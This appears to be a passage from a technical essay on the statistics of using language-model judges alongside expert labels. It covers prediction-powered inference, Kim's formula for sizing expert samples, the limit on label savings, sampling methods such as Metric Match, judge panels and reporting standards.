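estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the labelled outputs

For example, a judge might give 2,000 unlabelled outputs an average of 4.2 out of 5. On another 100 outputs, the experts' average is 3.6 and the judge's is 4.1, so the judge scores half a point too high. Subtracting that from 4.2 gives a corrected estimate of 3.7. On average over many samples, the corrected estimate is right however biased the judge is, though a poor judge makes it less precise.

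Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the estimate, where N is the number of unlabelled outputs and n the number of labelled ones:

variance = variance of the judge's grades / N + variance of (judge − expert) / n

Judge grades cost little, so the first part of the uncertainty can be almost zero. The second part is small when the judge's mistakes are consistent. A judge that is always half a point too generous adds no uncertainty, while one that is sometimes too harsh and sometimes too generous adds a lot. With a very erratic judge, the result can be less precise than the experts' grades alone. Giving the judge only partial weight, or none if it doesn't help, solves this problem.

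The table compares the methods for the judge in the previous example, with a true rate of 67%, 200 randomly chosen expert labels and unlimited judge grades.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±8.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight on the judge | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±5.1 points |

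The correction does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though the pass rate among those labels is itself a good estimate of the true rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling more outputs of whichever kind, good or bad, contributes more uncertainty. In this example, that would narrow the margin only to about 8.1 points, and someone has to grade an output to learn whether it is good or bad.

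The correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labels are for an older model's outputs. Suppose that only 50% of those outputs were good. The judge would have passed 60% of them. Prediction-powered inference would subtract that 10-point gap from the new model's 70% and get 60%, well below the true 67%. The correction still gives 67%, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but that is a strong assumption. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o agreed with clinicians much more closely on one chatbot's conversations than on another's, so reusing old labels on a new model is risky even with the correction.

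### How many expert labels a judge can save

Kim's design uses a method closely related to prediction-powered inference and derives a formula from it for planning a study. In the formula, n* is the number of expert ratings the study would need without a judge, N is the number of outputs the judge rates, and n is the number of those outputs that experts also rate. R² is the share of the variance in expert ratings that the judge's ratings explain, which is the square of the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

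If experts rated all N outputs, the variance of their average would be σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of single ratings. When they rate only n, the judge's ratings have to stand in for the rest, and the unexplained part of the variance, 1 − R², adds a penalty:

variance = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

The study should be as precise as one with n* expert ratings, whose variance is σ²/n*. Setting the two equal and cancelling σ² gives:

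N/n* = 1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)

Solving for n gives the number of expert ratings needed:

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

A study with 2,000 judge ratings and an R² of 0.7 needs 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or about 65, expert ratings to match the precision of 200 expert ratings alone. If R² is 0.3, it needs about 144.

| R² | Correlation | Expert ratings needed with 400 judge ratings | With 2,000 | With unlimited |
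|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 189 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 165 | 144 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 133 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 36 | 22 | 20 |

Improving the judge reduces the number of expert ratings needed much more than collecting additional judge ratings does. Even with unlimited judge ratings, that number can't fall below n* × (1 − R²).

Most judges in the earlier cases had correlations below 0.84. GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated with experts' at 0.59, which implies an R² of 0.35 and would reduce the number of expert ratings needed from 200 to about 135. Claude Opus 5.5's scores for student projects correlated with teaching assistants' at 0.74, which would reduce the number to about 95. It also marked the projects 41 points too low, but that wouldn't matter because the method removes a constant error.

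Disagreement among experts also limits the savings. Physicians grading record summaries had a reliability of about 0.57 for a single grade, so even a perfect judge could explain only about 57% of the variance in one physician's grades, and at least 86 of the 200 ratings would still be necessary. Averaging several physicians' grades raises this limit but requires several grades per output. Kim's formula covers only one rater per output and treats that rater's judgement as correct.

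The planner also has to know R² before the study starts. If a pilot with 30 outputs finds an R² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.85, and the study could need anywhere from 34 to 112 expert ratings. If the true value were 0.46 and the researchers collected only 65 ratings, the study would be about as precise as one with 118 expert ratings, not 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

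Concentrating expert time on the qualities a judge predicts badly, as Kim advises, saves only a modest amount of expert labeling. In one example, the judge's R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 grades and 0.3 for the other half. Under the best plan, experts rate 33 of the first half and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101 ratings.

Suppose a developer will evaluate ten versions of a system, paying the oncologists' price of $42 per grade. A one-time test in which three experts grade each of 100 outputs would cost about $12,500, while using 65 expert ratings in each of the ten evaluations would cost about $27,000. The extra spending protects against a judge whose errors change from one version to the next. This protection is worth more when the versions differ a lot or when a wrong result could harm patients.

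### Why a judge no better than the graded model saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings for yes-or-no grades. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the graded model's outputs that deserve to pass, no unbiased method can save more than half of the expert labels, even with unlimited judge grades. The proof assumes that researchers randomly choose the outputs for experts to label.

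Suppose a model produces 90 good outputs and 10 bad ones, and three judges each agree with the experts on 90 of the 100.

| Judge | Bad outputs failed (of 10) | Good outputs failed (of 90) | Most labels it can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 44% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Judge C passes every output, so it is useless for finding failures. Judge A flags every bad output, but half of its flags are wrong, so experts still have to determine how many are correct. When a model rarely fails, we can't learn much about its failures from a judge's grades unless the judge makes even fewer mistakes than the model.

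High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overstate one model's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so it could reverse the order of two models nearly 20 points apart. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on which GPT-4 was right 84% of the time. They used GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and several invented models that kept all of Claude's right answers and corrected some of its wrong ones. The better the invented model, the lower it ranked, because it lost credit wherever it was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

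The savings on real data were usually below the factor-of-two limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the gain in the effective number of labels never quite reached a factor of two. On MMLU the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, though judges that gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts did slightly better. In the earlier studies of LLM judges that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain was rarely more than 50%.

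The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the graded model could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Narrow criteria make judging easier. MKA's judge, which checks work products against expected values, had a kappa of 0.91 with experts, suggesting it could save roughly 80% of the labels for a pass rate on those criteria. The invented judge used earlier to explain macro F1, whose score matched GPT-4.1's on HealthBench, would save only about 17%. The theorem doesn't apply to that judge either, because its 79% agreement is slightly above the 77% pass rate.

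### Choosing which outputs the experts label

All of these methods have experts label a random sample. Unell and colleagues tried to find a better sample for a different purpose, measuring how well a judge agrees with people. Their method, Metric Match, works as follows:

1. The judge and several other language models grade all the outputs.
2. The researchers calculate the judge's agreement with the other models on the whole set.
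3. They draw 20 random subsets of the size they can afford.
4. They choose the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole set.
5. People grade that subset, and the researchers calculate the judge's agreement with them.

The method assumes that if a subset is typical of agreement between models, it is also typical of agreement between the judge and people. Unell and colleagues tested it with five judges on 15 sets of human grades, including SummEval's, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. Compared with random choice, it reduced the error in the estimated agreement by an average of 18.7% and needed an average of 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The two results are consistent, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

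For MedVAL, a collection of medical texts, 25 chosen labels were as good as 50 random ones for estimating the ICC. Unell and colleagues put the saving at about $1,042:

25 labels × 5 minutes × $500 an hour ≈ $1,042

Both the time and the price are assumptions. At $120 an hour, the saving would be $250.

A team that runs only one validation study can't count on the average gain. Metric Match had a lower error than random choice in 84% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but in only 54% of single trials. The advantage was greatest with very few labels. For the ICC, it did better than random choice in 64% of trials with five labels and 48% with 50. The method is inexpensive to try because language models do all the extra grading, but it doesn't make a tiny sample adequate. If a judge's scores correlate with experts' at 0.6 on 25 random outputs, the 95% interval runs from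 about 0.27 to 0.80, and a method that makes 25 labels as good as 50 would still leave a range of about 0.39 to 0.75. The choice of outputs could also mislead if the judge and the other models make the same errors, because their agreement would then look normal on the outputs where people disagree with them all.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses outputs for human grading one at a time. The method is more likely to choose an output when the human grade is hard to predict from the models' grades. To keep the average unbiased, it gives more weight to labels from outputs that were unlikely to be chosen. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average to within five points either way,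 while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

These totals look high because the intervals stay valid however often the researchers check the results and whenever they stop. If the researchers instead fix the number of labels in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 385 random labels. With a small budget and no need to stop early, fixing the number is probably the better choice.

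### Panels of judges that make the same mistakes

Using several LLM judges in place of more experts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. By the formula used earlier for SummEval's effective sample, seven equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 independent judges, and adding more such judges can't raise that number above two. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors are often highly correlated. This may help explain why a vote of three judges did no better than Gemini alone on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, although two of those judges were also weaker.

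Combining the verdicts of a panel of judges also takes expert labels. The most flexible method is a table that gives the experts' average grade for each pattern of verdicts. This can capture a case where two judges are reliable only when they agree. But seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, and seven judges who grade from 1 to 5 can produce 78,125, so with a few hundred labels, most patterns have few or none.

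Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler methods, including a weighted average adjusted to the experts' scale, across seven judges, four datasets and several label budgets. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11 of those. Tables became accurate on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a combination of six judges, but only once there were enough labels to cover the patterns. A simple average is therefore the safer choice with a small budget.

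Zhu and colleagues also point out that a team has to use one pool of labels to select the judges, fit the combination and check the result. If it divides 150 labels equally among these tasks, only 50 are left for the final check. Prediction-powered inference can correct a panel's average just as it can a single judge's, but the panel saves labels only to the extent that it predicts experts' grades better than its best member does.

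### What a report on a judge should state

*LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, proposes five forms with 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge. The forms cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Some questions ask for details that another team would need to repeat the work, such as the model version, the date of access, the full prompt and how the final score was calculated. Others ask which models and prompts the researchers tried and why they stopped, which helps a reader tell whether the reported judge came out best by chance.

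Chehbouni and colleagues treat agreement with people as only one kind of evidence that a judge is valid. They also ask what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect, what harm a wrong result could cause, and whether the quality should be evaluated at all. A judge of medical summaries needs stronger evidence than a judge of book reviews on a forum, even if both agree with people equally often.

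None of the questions explicitly covers the number of expert labels or a confidence interval for the agreement figure, although the accompanying text recommends statistical analysis where appropriate. For a pass rate, a report based on Lee and colleagues' method could add the judge's raw rate, its sensitivity and specificity, the number of good and bad outputs used to measure them, and the corrected rate with an interval that reflects both the judge's grades and the expert labels. For numerical grades, reporting R² would let the next team plan its own sample.

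A report should also state how the researchers chose the labelled outputs. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend testing a judge on a mix of random and deliberately difficult cases, which is a good way to find its weaknesses. But the difficult cases will usually make the judge look less accurate than it is in normal use, and a correction that includes them will be wrong. If 50 of 100 labels come from difficult cases, researchers can estimate the judge's accuracy in normal use only from the 50 random ones. If the judge agrees with the experts on 70% of those, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.
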